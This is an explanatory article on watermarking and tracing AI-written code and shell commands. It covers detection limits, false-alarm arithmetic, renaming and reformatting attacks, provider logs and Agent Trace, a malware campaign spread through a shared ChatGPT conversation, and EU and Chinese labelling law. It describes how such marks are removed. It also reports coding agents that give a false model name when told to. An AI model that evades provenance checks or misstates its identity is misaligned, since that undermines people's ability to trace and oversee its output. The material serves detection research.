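M · r ≡ c (mod 2)

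where r lists the states of the anchor points and c the bits of the message. The detector parses a program, reads off r and c and repeats the checks. It does this separately for names and for structure, and it reports a mark if either set passes. It doesn't need the model, the prompt or any entropies.

Nie and colleagues detected an average of 99.2% of the marked programs that GPT-4 and StarCoder wrote. Marking left the pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP unchanged and lowered the rate on APPS, a larger set of programming problems, by 0.14 points. In the same comparison, SWEET lowered StarCoder's pass rate by 2.4 points on HumanEval and 7.6 on MBPP.

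Four checks alone are weak evidence, because a random pattern passes them about one time in 16. Even so, the detector raised no false alarms on StarCoder's unmarked HumanEval programs, probably because it ignores code in which every anchor point is a 0, and few people give a Python variable a name like `Factorial_val`. The low false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on how odd the marked code looks.

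Short programs often have too few anchor points to carry a message. Even after Nie and colleagues dropped programs of fewer than five lines, only 70 solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems had room for four bits. Of 760 APPS programs, 361 had room for seven bits. The detector also needs complete, syntactically valid code, and Nie and colleagues say that marking arbitrary fragments would take fundamentally different techniques.

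A second difficulty is finding rules that never change what a program does. In *CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a language model applies a rule for each 1 in the message and leaves the code alone for each 0. One rule rewrites `a/b` as `a*(1/b)`. With whole numbers in Java, 7/2 is 3, but 7*(1/2) is 0. Another swaps the two sides of `a && b`, which can crash a program if `a` was there to check that `b` is safe to evaluate. Xu and colleagues report that over 99% of marked programs passed their tests in each language where they ran the code, so the language model must usually have avoided such cases. They claim a function can hold up to 32 bits, but their detector has to find the original code and compare it with the marked version.

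Two systems from October 2026 try to make such marks survive renaming. *SynMark* (2026) describes one that embeds an eight-bit message during sampling, using a key tied to a learned summary of the code's meaning. The system learns these summaries from differently written versions of the same program. The other, PlaceMark, hides 64 bits in how a large project distributes its modules. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) reports that renaming every local variable in projects such as Django caused no errors in the message. A command's handful of words leaves much less room for this method than Django's hundreds of files.

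### Twenty ways to list a directory

Suppose a user asks for a detailed list of all files in the current directory, including hidden ones. These commands all do the same thing:

```bash
ls -la
ls -al
ls -l -a
ls -a -l
ls -l --all
ls --all --format=long
ls -la .
```

A command can combine the two flags in either order, which gives two forms. It can also list them separately in either order, each by its short or long name, which gives eight more. (O'Reilly's list of `ls` options pairs `-a` with `--all`, for instance, but macOS's `ls` accepts only the short names.) Each of these ten forms can also take a dot for the current directory, which brings the total to 20.

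If a model used all 20 equally often, the command would have 4.3 bits of entropy. The limit for a single output would then cap a distortion-free watermark's detection rate at 20% for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and at 0.002% for a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

In practice, people use only a few of these forms. For *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization*, Schröder and Cito (2020) collected 2.2 million aliases, which are short names that users define for longer commands, from GitHub. Among the `ls` commands in these aliases, 2.74% had the flags `-la` and 1.92% had `-al`. None of the other forms above was among the ten most common ways to use `ls`. A choice between two forms in those proportions has just under one bit of entropy, which lowers the highest possible detection rate to 2%. The entropy is even lower for a model that strongly prefers `ls -la`.

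The same habit is common in longer programs. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) give the example of `i = i+1`, which most programmers would strongly prefer to `i = 1+i`. They rewrote expressions from Java and Python projects in equivalent ways, and a language model generally assigned the new versions a lower probability than the originals. In an experiment, human readers also tended to prefer the forms that the model rated as more likely.

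Many people type `ls -la`, so its appearance doesn't show that a model wrote it. A provider could make its model write `ls --all --format=long .` more often. Few people use that form, so flagging it would cause few false alarms overall. But people who prefer long option names would risk being flagged every time they used it, and a user who expected `ls -la` might notice the difference.

### Comments

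A provider could also put the mark in text that the computer ignores, such as comments. A comment can be worded in many ways, so it has much more entropy than the command beside it. It would have to be long, though, because the green list in the earlier example needed about 110 tokens even with an evenly balanced choice at every token.

Whether a comment is harmless depends on the shell, the program that reads what a user types into the terminal. According to *3.1.3 Comments* in GNU's Bash manual, the Bash shell treats a word beginning with `#` as the start of a comment and ignores the rest of the line. This also applies to typed or pasted commands unless the user has turned it off, so `ls -la # show hidden files` normally does the same thing as `ls -la`.

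In zsh, the default shell on macOS since 2019, typed commands can contain comments only if the user has turned on an option called `INTERACTIVE_COMMENTS`, according to the zsh manual as quoted in *Zshインタラクティブモードでコメントアウトを使用する* (Nakagami, 2025). The developer Bart Schaefer explained on the Zsh Mailing List in 2014 that the option is off by default because it always has been, and that changing this might break things people rely on. *bash to zsh allowing comments in interactive shells* (2019), a blog post, complains that a line copied from a zsh script may therefore behave differently when pasted into zsh itself.

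With the option off, zsh passes the words of the comment to the command. For `ls`, this produces a few error messages about missing files. But if a user pastes `rm -r build # also clears cache`, the command tries to delete `build`, `#`, `also`, `clears` and `cache`, so the user loses any folder called `cache`. An apostrophe in the comment opens a quotation, and zsh then waits for the closing mark instead of running the command.

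In configuration files, a comment is harmless in YAML but makes a strict JSON parser reject the whole file.

### Spacing and invisible characters

A shell treats any number of spaces between words as one. The `find` command has eight gaps, so writing one or two spaces in each would give 256 versions, or 8 bits, without changing what it does. In theory, that is enough for full detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But double spaces are easy to see in a terminal, and extra spaces are not always harmless. Long commands often use a backslash at the end of a line to continue onto the next. If a space follows the backslash, the shell runs the first part by itself. Python uses indentation to group lines, and YAML does not allow tabs for indentation.

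Many programmers also run a formatter, which rewrites code in a standard layout and removes marks in the spacing. Nie and colleagues ran marked Python programs through the formatter Black. Their own mark, which doesn't use spacing, survived in 97% to 100% of programs. ACW, an older system whose rules include formatting, did poorly. So did SWEET, because the new layout changed how the text split into tokens. CLASP's rules include blank lines and spaces around operators, which a formatter can also undo.

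A watermark made of invisible characters doesn't depend on the model's entropy. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen, and a no-break space, which looks like an ordinary space. Software could hide 20 bits by adding 20 invisible characters, each one of two kinds. A person would hardly ever type such a sequence by accident, so a detector could identify the mark with near certainty even in a short command. Anyone who knows about the mark can remove it with a search and replace.

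No-break spaces and zero-width spaces are riskier to insert in code than comments. Shells normally separate words only at ordinary spaces, tabs and line breaks. If a no-break space stands between `ls` and `-la`, the shell looks for a single program called `ls -la` and reports that it doesn't exist. Python stops with a syntax error at a zero-width space outside a string or comment, and JSON does not allow either character between its values. The worst cases produce no error at first. If a zero-width space follows the name in `mkdir build`, the command creates a folder that looks like `build` in a listing, but `cd build` fails.

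## What a single pasted command can show

When chatbots give a command, they usually also explain what it does and warn about its risks, and they often add an alternative. Most users copy only the command, so anyone who later examines the terminal has only the part of the answer with the weakest watermark.

### From the chat window to the terminal

Suppose a user asks how to upload a website to a server while skipping two folders. The chatbot answers with a 200-token explanation and this command:

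```bash
rsync -avz --exclude node_modules --exclude .git /path/to/site/ user@your-server:/var/www/site/
```

The table tracks a green-list watermark with γ = 0.5 from the full answer to the command the user runs. The figures are invented, but the explanation's 160 green tokens are close to the average Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured in news-like passages of the same length.

| What the detector has | Tokens counted | Green | z-score |
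|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 232 | 179 | 8.3 |
| The command and the token before it | 32 | 19 | 1.1 |
| The command alone | 31 | 18 | 0.9 |
| The command with the user's own path and host name | 31 | 16 | 0.2 |
| The same, with repeated pairs counted once | 30 | 15 | 0.0 |

Almost the entire drop comes from copying the command without the explanation around it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a detector can still flag low-entropy text if the surrounding text has enough entropy.

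The detector also can't determine whether `rsync` was green, because its colour depends on the token before it, which was part of the chat and never reached the terminal. This loses only one token, but a scheme that computes each colour from the four preceding tokens would lose four, an eighth of this command.

The command doesn't work until the user replaces `/path/to/site/` and `user@your-server`. Replacing them removes their signal, as with an invented directory in the earlier `find` command. The detector counts the user's path and host name like any other tokens, and about half of those tokens are green by chance. The token after each replacement may also change colour. A coding agent would have filled in the real names itself, but names copied from the project carry little signal.

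The second `--exclude` repeats a pair of tokens, which the detector counts only once. Ignoring the repeat loses little evidence of a watermark because the model's output there was almost fully predictable.

Many commands are too short to pass the test. With half the vocabulary green, a text needs at least 16 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, even if every token is green.

### Renaming and rewriting

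Researchers have measured the effect of editing on whole programs rather than commands. In the renaming test mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues replaced variable names in 273 watermarked MBPP programs with random strings of two to five characters. The AUROC of all three watermarks they tested fell as they renamed more variables. SWEET's score remained the highest, though it dropped to about 0.8. Nie and colleagues point out that a new name may also split into a different number of tokens, such as five instead of two, which disrupts the groups of tokens that the detector examines.

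Later tests found the same weakness. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) reports that replacing half the names lowered SWEET's AUROC by 0.21 and SrcMarker's by 0.07. The paper's own system, RoSeMary, stayed above 0.93, but its AUROC was 0.73 after the model Qwen2.5-Coder restructured the code. If marked and unmarked scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 catches about 13% of marked samples at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.73 catches about 7%.

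*RoCoMark* (2026) compares four watermarks, including SWEET and RoSeMary, and finds that all become harder to detect as the share of renamed variables rises to 50%. It also tests rewriting of marked code by five language models and finds that the damage depends on both the model and the instructions. Xu and colleagues renamed up to 100% of variables and found that CLASP, whose detector can use the likely original code, recovered more of its hidden message than two older systems did.

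Reformatting can also remove a mark, as the earlier test with the formatter Black showed. A user can reformat a command by joining lines that the chatbot split with backslashes, which changes the tokens at every join.

Huang and colleagues calculated the best possible detection rate against a user who edits the output. For the earlier four-form command, such edits reduce the best guaranteed detection rate from 4% to 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The user can replace any of the four forms with any other, since they all do the same thing. The detector is therefore certain to catch an edited copy only under keys for which it flags all four forms. It may flag each form under at most 1% of keys, so it can flag all four under at most 1%.

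### Pasting a marked piece into a longer file

A user may also paste a marked passage into a file that someone else wrote. Suppose 100 tokens of a 1,000-token file are marked and 80 of those are green, while the other 900 contain 450 green tokens. The whole file has a z-score of only 1.9, although the marked passage alone would score 6.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) addresses this with WinMax, a test that searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score. In one of the paper's experiments, the marked text makes up only 10% of a document and is scattered over three places in it. Scattering weakens the test. If the 100 marked tokens in the example are split into three equal pieces, each piece alone scores about 3.5.

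WinMax also needs a higher threshold than an ordinary test, because the highest score among many stretches will be fairly high even in unmarked text. A 1,000-token file, for example, has 981 stretches of 20 tokens. A 20-token command can score at most 4.5, which requires every token to be green, so WinMax helps much more with pasted functions than with pasted commands.

### How often a flag would be right

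Suppose nobody edits the four-form command and the provider uses the best possible watermark. The detection rate is then 4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a model wrote 5% of all such commands, 10,000 of them break down as follows:

| Who wrote the command | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 500 | 4% of 500 = 20 |
| People | 9,500 | 1% of 9,500 = 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 115 |

Only 20 of the 115 flags are correct, or about 17%. A missing flag is even less informative. The model wrote 480 of the 9,885 unflagged commands, or 4.9%, almost exactly the share an investigator would have assumed without a test.

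A stricter threshold makes flags much rarer but no more reliable. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the best detection rate is four in a million, so still only 17% of flags are right. To make 95% of flags right when a model wrote 5% of the commands, the detection rate must be at least 361 times the false-alarm rate. The limit for a single output means the command would need at least 361 possible forms, or about 8.5 bits of entropy if they were equally likely.

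The result also depends on what share of the commands the model wrote. If it wrote half of them, 80% of the flagged commands would be the model's. The model might realistically write half the commands on a computer where a coding agent does much of the work, but the investigator would need evidence other than the command to know that.

### Adding up several commands

Weak evidence from many commands can add up to strong evidence, which is the best reason not to dismiss watermarks in commands. The four-form command has an average of 1.25 bits of entropy. Sixteen independent commands of this kind have 20 bits in total, enough for full detection at a false-alarm rate of one in a million if all combinations were equally likely.

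They are not equally likely, so 16 commands are not quite enough. Huang and colleagues' formula gives a maximum detection rate of about 59% for 16 commands, and it takes 21 to exceed 90%. Still, 59% is much higher than the rate for a single command. If a model wrote 5% of such sets of 16 commands, more than 99.99% of flags would be correct.

These figures assume an ideal detector that knows every prompt. An ordinary detector that adds up scores needs more commands. If the average command has a z-score of 0.5, 64 independent commands have a combined score of 4, because the combined score grows with the square root of their number. *WaterSearch* (2025) uses a similar approach for text that it marks in chunks. Its detector tries several random seeds for each chunk, keeps the highest green count and combines the results over the document. The highest of several counts tends to be high even in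 unmarked text, and the test accounts for this.

Pooling works well only if the commands come from the same source and the model's choices are reasonably independent. A script copied whole from one answer meets the first condition, as does the log of an agent's session, in which one model may have written dozens of commands. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark for an agent's trajectory, its whole sequence of actions. The aim is to let developers recognise their agents after a reseller has changed the brand name or substituted a cheaper model.

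Independent choices are harder to get, because a model that writes `--all` instead of `-a` in the first line of a script will probably use long option names in the rest. The later lines therefore have less entropy than the first. A script that runs the same `rsync` command on ten servers also provides hardly more evidence than a single copy of the command.

A person's command history often fails the first condition. It may contain commands from two chatbots, a colleague and an old forum post, along with many the person typed from memory. If the marked model wrote only a quarter of the commands, the detector needs 16 times as many commands to reach the same score (1,024 instead of 64).

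An investigator who selects suspicious commands after seeing their scores is more likely to get a false positive. Among 1,000 unmarked commands with normally distributed z-scores, the highest 16 average about 2.5. Combining those 16 as if they had been chosen in advance gives a score of 10, even though no model wrote any of them. The investigator therefore has to decide which commands belong together before running the test, based on, for example, a shared session number or file.

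### Did any model write it?

Tracing a command can mean finding out whether any model wrote it, whether a particular model wrote it, or whether a particular person copied it, and each question needs different evidence.

A watermark test is poorly suited to the first question because it detects only watermarks made with the key it uses. Other companies use other keys, and many people run open models without a watermark. Classifiers need no key, so they could in principle recognise output from all these models.

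Classifiers now do very well on long programs similar to their training data. *Droid* (2025) describes a classifier that was trained on about a million code samples and reached an F1 score of 99.25%. When the researchers gave it only the first 128 tokens of each program instead of 512, the score fell to 94.9%. A smaller version fell from 99.2% to 91.9%. Even 128 tokens is several times the length of a typical command.

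Unfamiliar code lowers detectors' scores much more. The smaller *Droid* classifier, when trained only on general-purpose code, scored 99.3% on such code but 53.7% on solutions to algorithmic problems. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of detectors on two million samples from people and 77 models. The average macro F1 score, which gives each class equal weight, was 0.63 when both the language and the kind of code were familiar, and 0.20 when only the language was. On the whole test set, none of the trained detectors beat random guessing, which scored 0.46. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model without special training for the task, scored 0.62 on a sample when told to reason step by step.

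*AICD Bench* excludes programs of fewer than six lines, so its results don't apply directly to commands. Orel and colleagues acknowledge that excluding extremely short code makes the set less representative. They also found that naming patterns are among the main clues to machine-written code. A user who renames variables or fills in a path therefore removes evidence that both the classifier and the watermark detector use.

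Results from SemEval-2026, a research competition with a task on machine-written code, are more encouraging. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on test data with unfamiliar languages and kinds of code. But the programs were again much longer than a command. According to *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026), Python code in the training data averages 442 characters when written by people and 1,027 when written by models. The earlier `find` command has 59 characters.

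Length can be a clue in such data. The models' Python programs were longer than people's, while their C++ and Java programs were shorter. A classifier could use that difference in a test, but a one-line command offers no comparable clue.

### Did this model write it?

A provider with the key can test for its own model's watermark, subject to the limits above. It needs even more evidence to tell several of its own models apart.

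Identifying a model by style is also difficult. The best classifier in *AICD Bench* reached a macro F1 of 0.33 at choosing between human authors and 11 families of models. It correctly labelled 81% of OpenAI's programs but only 7% of DeepSeek's, and it labelled nearly half of StarCoder's as human. On a similar task with ten families, Chauhan and Nur's standard classifier had an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro F1 of only 0.086. People had written 88.4% of the programs, so a classifier that labelled every program as human would have had the same accuracy.

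Larger samples of a model's behaviour reveal more about it. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) looks for signs of particular coding agents in 33,580 pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. For shell commands, the most impressive result comes from Ediga and Chattopadhyay's Trace (not the watermark of the same name). *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trace identified the model family behind an attacking agent in 98% of sessions from the commands the agent ran on a honeypot, a decoy computer.

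That result shows that commands can identify their source without a watermark if there are enough of them. Trace used a whole session, though, and only distinguished among seven models in a single attack scenario. Its test didn't include commands from people or other models.

Pasquini and colleagues get more evidence by making the agent write prose. Their decoy services require documents such as a risk assessment or a rollback plan before handing over fake credentials. From this text alone, a classifier identified the correct one of 15 models in 45% of attacks on one service and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. The classifier ignores identifiers and fixed parts of the protocol, for much the same reason that SWEET ignores forced tokens.

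The services also prompt the agent to name its model. Combining the agents' answers with the classifier's output raised accuracy to more than 90%. In a separate test with six models, the researchers told the agents to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. In 77% of those runs, the classifier still identified the correct model from the prose. One of the decoys also records every shell command, but Pasquini and colleagues have not yet tried to identify models from these commands.

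### Did this person copy it?

Neither a watermark nor a classifier can show from a command alone whether the person who pasted it used a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot writes a watermarked command, the user who asked for it posts it on a forum, and 500 readers paste it into their terminals. All 501 copies have the same watermark. A reader who types the command by hand also reproduces the watermark, as does someone who has never seen the post but happens to write the same characters.

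A provider could give each customer a different mark, although a short command has almost no room for one. Even a perfect mark would identify only the account that requested the command. The account holder may have sent it to a colleague or put it in a project's installation instructions. An agent may also have run it without anyone copying it.

Pasquini and colleagues make a similar distinction for cyberattacks. Investigators have traditionally asked who is behind an attack, while the decoys help determine which model and software are carrying it out. In one campaign they cite, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek, and also identified the agent software, from session logs and configuration files that the attacker accidentally exposed.

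## Tracing commands through records instead of wording

The attacker in the Palo Alto Networks case revealed the use of the model by leaving session logs exposed. Records like these can trace even a completely predictable command, because the software records where the text came from instead of hiding a signal in it. Keeping the record connected to the command is difficult once someone copies, edits or shares the command.

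### Looking a command up in the provider's logs

A provider can keep copies of everything its model writes and search them later. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) call this logging in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* and define it as recording and indexing content word for word. Their Code is a set of voluntary rules that providers can follow to comply with the EU's marking law. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that the method requires a registry database.

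A provider that doesn't want to store the text itself can store hashes:

1. The software splits each answer into pieces that a user might copy, such as code blocks and single lines, and removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces.
2. It hashes each piece and stores the hash with the time, and perhaps with the model and the account.
3. To check a suspect command, it cleans up and hashes the command in the same way, then looks for the result in the database.

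Without the first step, a command copied out of a longer answer would never match, because the hash of the whole answer is different.

A lookup can work even when the model had no choice of wording, as long as the command is rare. A user-supplied path such as `/var/log/myapp` adds nothing to a watermark, but few other people have a directory with that name, so a match in the log is good evidence. The placeholder in the earlier `rsync` command makes a match less likely, because replacing even one character of it produces a completely different hash.

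A provider that keeps the full text could search for near matches and ignore paths and host names. It would then find the edited `rsync` command, along with every other `rsync` command with the same flags.

A log match is worthless for a common command such as `ls -la`. Any large provider's log will contain it, so every copy matches, including those typed by people who have never used a chatbot. The match shows only that the model once wrote the command, not that the model wrote it first. A user may have found the command on a forum and asked the chatbot to explain it, and the chatbot may have repeated it in the answer.

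Timestamps can rule out some of these cases. If the command ran before the model wrote it in a particular answer, that answer can't have been the source. But a timestamp alone rarely identifies the source. Suppose a model writes a certain command 1,000 times a day for users around the world, and a server log shows that someone ran it at 14:03. The chance that the model wrote it for at least one user in the preceding five minutes is about 97%, regardless of who ran it on the server.

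Account data makes the match much stronger. Suppose the suspect's account received the command in those five minutes, and that it receives this command about once a month. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of this coincidence would be about 1 in 8,600. The real chance is higher, because someone working on a task may ask a chatbot about a command and then use one they already had in their notes. Still, this is far better evidence than any watermark could provide for a single command.

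A provider's log is no help if the command came from another company's model or from an open model on the user's own computer. The log may also no longer exist by the time anyone asks.

### The privacy cost

Commands often contain host names, user names and sometimes passwords, so a log of them is sensitive. Hashing the commands protects them badly, because anyone who obtains the database can hash a million common commands within seconds and see which ones match. Hashing protects long, unusual text quite well because nobody can guess the text. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from testing guesses this way, but the provider still can.

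The Code limits such logs to output data. Users must be able to control what the provider stores and for how long, and the provider must delete entries that have served their purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues also state that the Code creates no general commitment to keep prompts or monitor users. A provider can use a log that follows these rules to confirm that its model wrote a command, but not to show who requested it. That would require account data, which would make a match more persuasive but also make the log more intrusive.

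Submitting a text for checking creates another risk, because it may reveal a secret to the provider. The Code requires providers to delete submitted text after the check and encourages them to accept a derivative that doesn't reveal the text's meaning. A hash would hide the contents of an essay, but the provider could still guess a short command from its hash.

### Records kept by agents and editors

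Software on the user's side can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording each command's source when the command runs. A coding agent's session log can contain the user's request, the command and its result. Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, writes that every company in its industry has independently started giving each conversation a web address where the full context can be retrieved.

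When a person pastes a command into a shell, the history file stores the command and, depending on the settings, the time. It doesn't store whether the person copied the command from a chatbot or a forum, or typed it from memory. A terminal with a built-in assistant could record that the assistant inserted a command, but it couldn't identify the source of text pasted from a browser.

Programmers keep most source code in Git, a system that saves changes in groups called commits. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that it can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. An agent can add a trailer, a line at the end of the commit's message, such as `Co-authored-by:` followed by the tool's name. But a trailer applies to the whole commit, so if an agent wrote five of its 200 lines, the trailer doesn't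 show which five.

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published *Agent Trace*, an open specification meant to provide a finer record. Any company's tools can use it. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes its purpose as recording which AI wrote which lines, and in which conversation. The trace links to the conversation instead of including it, which Cognition notes helps keep personal data out of the trace.

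Suppose an agent writes lines 10 to 19 of a deployment script, with an `rsync` command on line 12. A colleague later adds three lines at the top, which moves the command to line 15. An investigator can use `git blame` to find which commit introduced the command and on which line. The trace for that commit shows that the agent wrote line 12 and gives the address of the conversation. But if the colleague changes the host name in the command, `git blame` points to the colleague's commit, and the investigator has to go back through the history to find the agent.

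Cursor published Agent Trace as version 0.1.0, with the status "RFC", or request for comments. In April 2026, Thoughtworks saw early interest from teams and recommended assessing it. The specification leaves the storage location up to each tool, so two teams that use it may keep their records in different places.

Some tools already write such records. The open-source tool agentdiff connects to Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Copilot and several other agents. For each commit, it stores the agent's name, the model, an excerpt of the prompt and the exact line ranges, then digitally signs the record. The signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the holder of the signing key signed it, but not that the record was correct. The prompt excerpt makes the record easier to understand, but everyone with access to the repository may be able to read the excerpt.

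| Record | What it connects | How the connection breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shell history | A command and an account on the computer | The shell never records the source |
| Agent session log | A command, a model and a conversation | Someone copies the command to another computer or deletes the log |
| Commit trailer | A whole commit and a tool | A developer removes the trailer or writes a false one |
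| Line-level trace | Lines of a file, a model and a conversation | A developer pastes the code from a browser, or later edits hide the original commit |

Line-level traces cover only committed files, so they miss the `rsync` command when a developer runs it in a terminal and never saves it in a script. The agent's session log is therefore the most useful record for commands, if the agent ran them itself.

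### Signed metadata

A file can also carry its own record of origin. For formats that support metadata, the Code requires a note in the file on whether AI generated or changed the content, with a digital signature and, where possible, a timestamp. The Code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC says only C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, meets the Code's criteria. Anyone can check such a signature without the secret key that a watermark detector needs.

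This works for what Bontcheva and colleagues call containerised text, such as PDFs, Word documents and HTML files. They write that free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't transport metadata. A shell script or a YAML file is also just a sequence of characters. A provider could put a signed note in a comment or a separate file, but the user can easily leave either behind.

Even when a document such as a PDF is properly signed, copying a command from it does not copy the signed record of the whole file. The clipboard receives the characters and perhaps their formatting, and the terminal then accepts only the characters.

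The C2PA specification now has a workaround for plain text that stores the record in the text itself as invisible Unicode characters. Those characters can survive copying, but a user who copies only the command from a longer answer may leave them behind. If they end up in the command, they can break it, as the zero-width spaces described earlier can. A signature covers the exact text, so it no longer matches once the user replaces a placeholder.

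### A harmful command from a ChatGPT page

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* (2025) describes how the security company traced a pasted command while investigating an alert on 5 December 2025. A Mac user had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS" and clicked on a result that led to a shared ChatGPT conversation. The conversation contained polite instructions and a command described as safe, which the user pasted into the terminal.

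The command contained a web address encoded in base64, which writes data as letters and digits and makes an address unreadable at a glance. The command fetched a script that asked for the user's password, used it to take full control of the computer and installed AMOS, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. The conversation was a real one on OpenAI's website, but an attacker had created it for this purpose.

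Huntress first looked for the usual sources, such as a phishing email or a fake installer, and found none. It traced the infection to the Google search and from there to the conversation, which was still online. It then tried several variations of the search, including "how to clear data on iMac", and found the same kind of result. Huntress doesn't say which record on the computer revealed the search, though browser history would be an obvious candidate.

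Other accounts support the main findings. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) also reports that a forensic investigation led back to the search. The Eclectic Light Company repeated the search and reached a ChatGPT page with a command to copy (*How online search and AI can install malware*, 2025). It found the page among Google's sponsored results, whereas Huntress mostly attributes the page's position to manipulated search rankings. Tech Edition (2025) reports that the security company Kaspersky discovered a similar campaign, in which paid adverts led to a shared ChatGPT conversation. The attackers had manipulated that conversation to show only installation instructions for a supposed ChatGPT program.

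None of this depended on how the command was worded. A watermark would probably not have helped, because the attacker must have supplied the harmful address and the model would only have copied it. Even a perfect watermark would only have shown that ChatGPT generated the command, and the investigators needed to find the person who had set up the conversation.

A provider's log would have been more helpful. The encoded address was unusual enough that a match was unlikely to be a coincidence, and the log could have led investigators to the account that created the page. Huntress also found a conversation on Grok, xAI's chatbot, with nearly the same instructions but a slightly different encoded address, so the address in a victim's command could help investigators work out which page the victim had used. But the log wouldn't have shown who pasted the command, because the victim never asked ChatGPT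 for it.

The operating system's record of origin didn't help either. macOS normally attaches a quarantine mark to downloaded files, which lets its Gatekeeper feature check them before they run. Huntress notes that files downloaded with the `curl` command don't get this mark and that Gatekeeper doesn't inspect commands pasted into the terminal, so the user saw no warning.

### What the law requires

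Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, audio, images and video. They must also make the marks detectable as far as is technically feasible. These duties have applied in full since 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission (2026) interprets the duty as excluding code. Its guidelines of 20 July 2026 exempt anything written in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language for a computer to interpret or run. They list scripts and YAML and JSON configuration as examples, and the exemption may include comments that are an integral part of the code. The earlier Python function, `find` command and Docker Compose file would all be exempt, but a chatbot's explanation of the command would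 not, because it is ordinary text. Anthropic therefore does more than the Commission asks when it watermarks Claude's code, and OpenAI could leave code unmarked without going against the guidelines.

This answered a question raised months earlier, when the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the Code, asked for advice on how to mark software code and very short texts. The guidelines aren't binding, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act* (2026), so the answer isn't final. They are also hard to reconcile with the Code on HTML. The Code treats HTML files as text that needs both signed metadata and a watermark, while the guidelines exclude markup languages, which include HTML. A sensible reading is that a web page written as a document needs a mark and HTML written as part of a program doesn't, but neither text makes that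 distinction.

The Commission reasons that marking is meant to protect people from deception, and that content not intended for people to interpret or act on falls outside that aim. The Mac user read a command, acted on it and was deceived. But a mark would hardly have prevented this, because it would have confirmed that the text came from ChatGPT, which was why the user trusted it.

Providers that sign the Code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection may be less reliable than it is for very long text. Shorter text is exempt because Bontcheva and colleagues consider 200 tokens the shortest length at which current methods reach even a basic level of reliability. They expect the limit to fall as methods improve. A typical command would be too short to require a watermark even if the guidelines didn't exclude code. According to the European Commission, about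 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026.

The guidelines also exempt providers from marking an agent's reasoning or actions that people aren't meant to see directly, such as a web request. A command that an agent runs in the background would probably be exempt even without the exclusion for code.

The law doesn't fill these gaps by requiring logs. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the first draft of the Code required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", while the final version makes both optional. Bontcheva and colleagues add that neither is sufficient on its own. The Commission's guidelines are more flexible. They list logging among the possible marking techniques and allow a provider to rely on a single technique. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could try to comply through logs alone, but it would have to convince the authorities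 that the logs are effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' systems.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. Chatbot providers must show a visible label with generated text and put a hidden one in the metadata of files. The label in the chat window isn't copied when a user pastes a command into a terminal. The rules create a record when a provider gives a user text without the visible label. The provider may do this if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the text, and must then keep logs, including who received it, for at least six months. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, but not in text.
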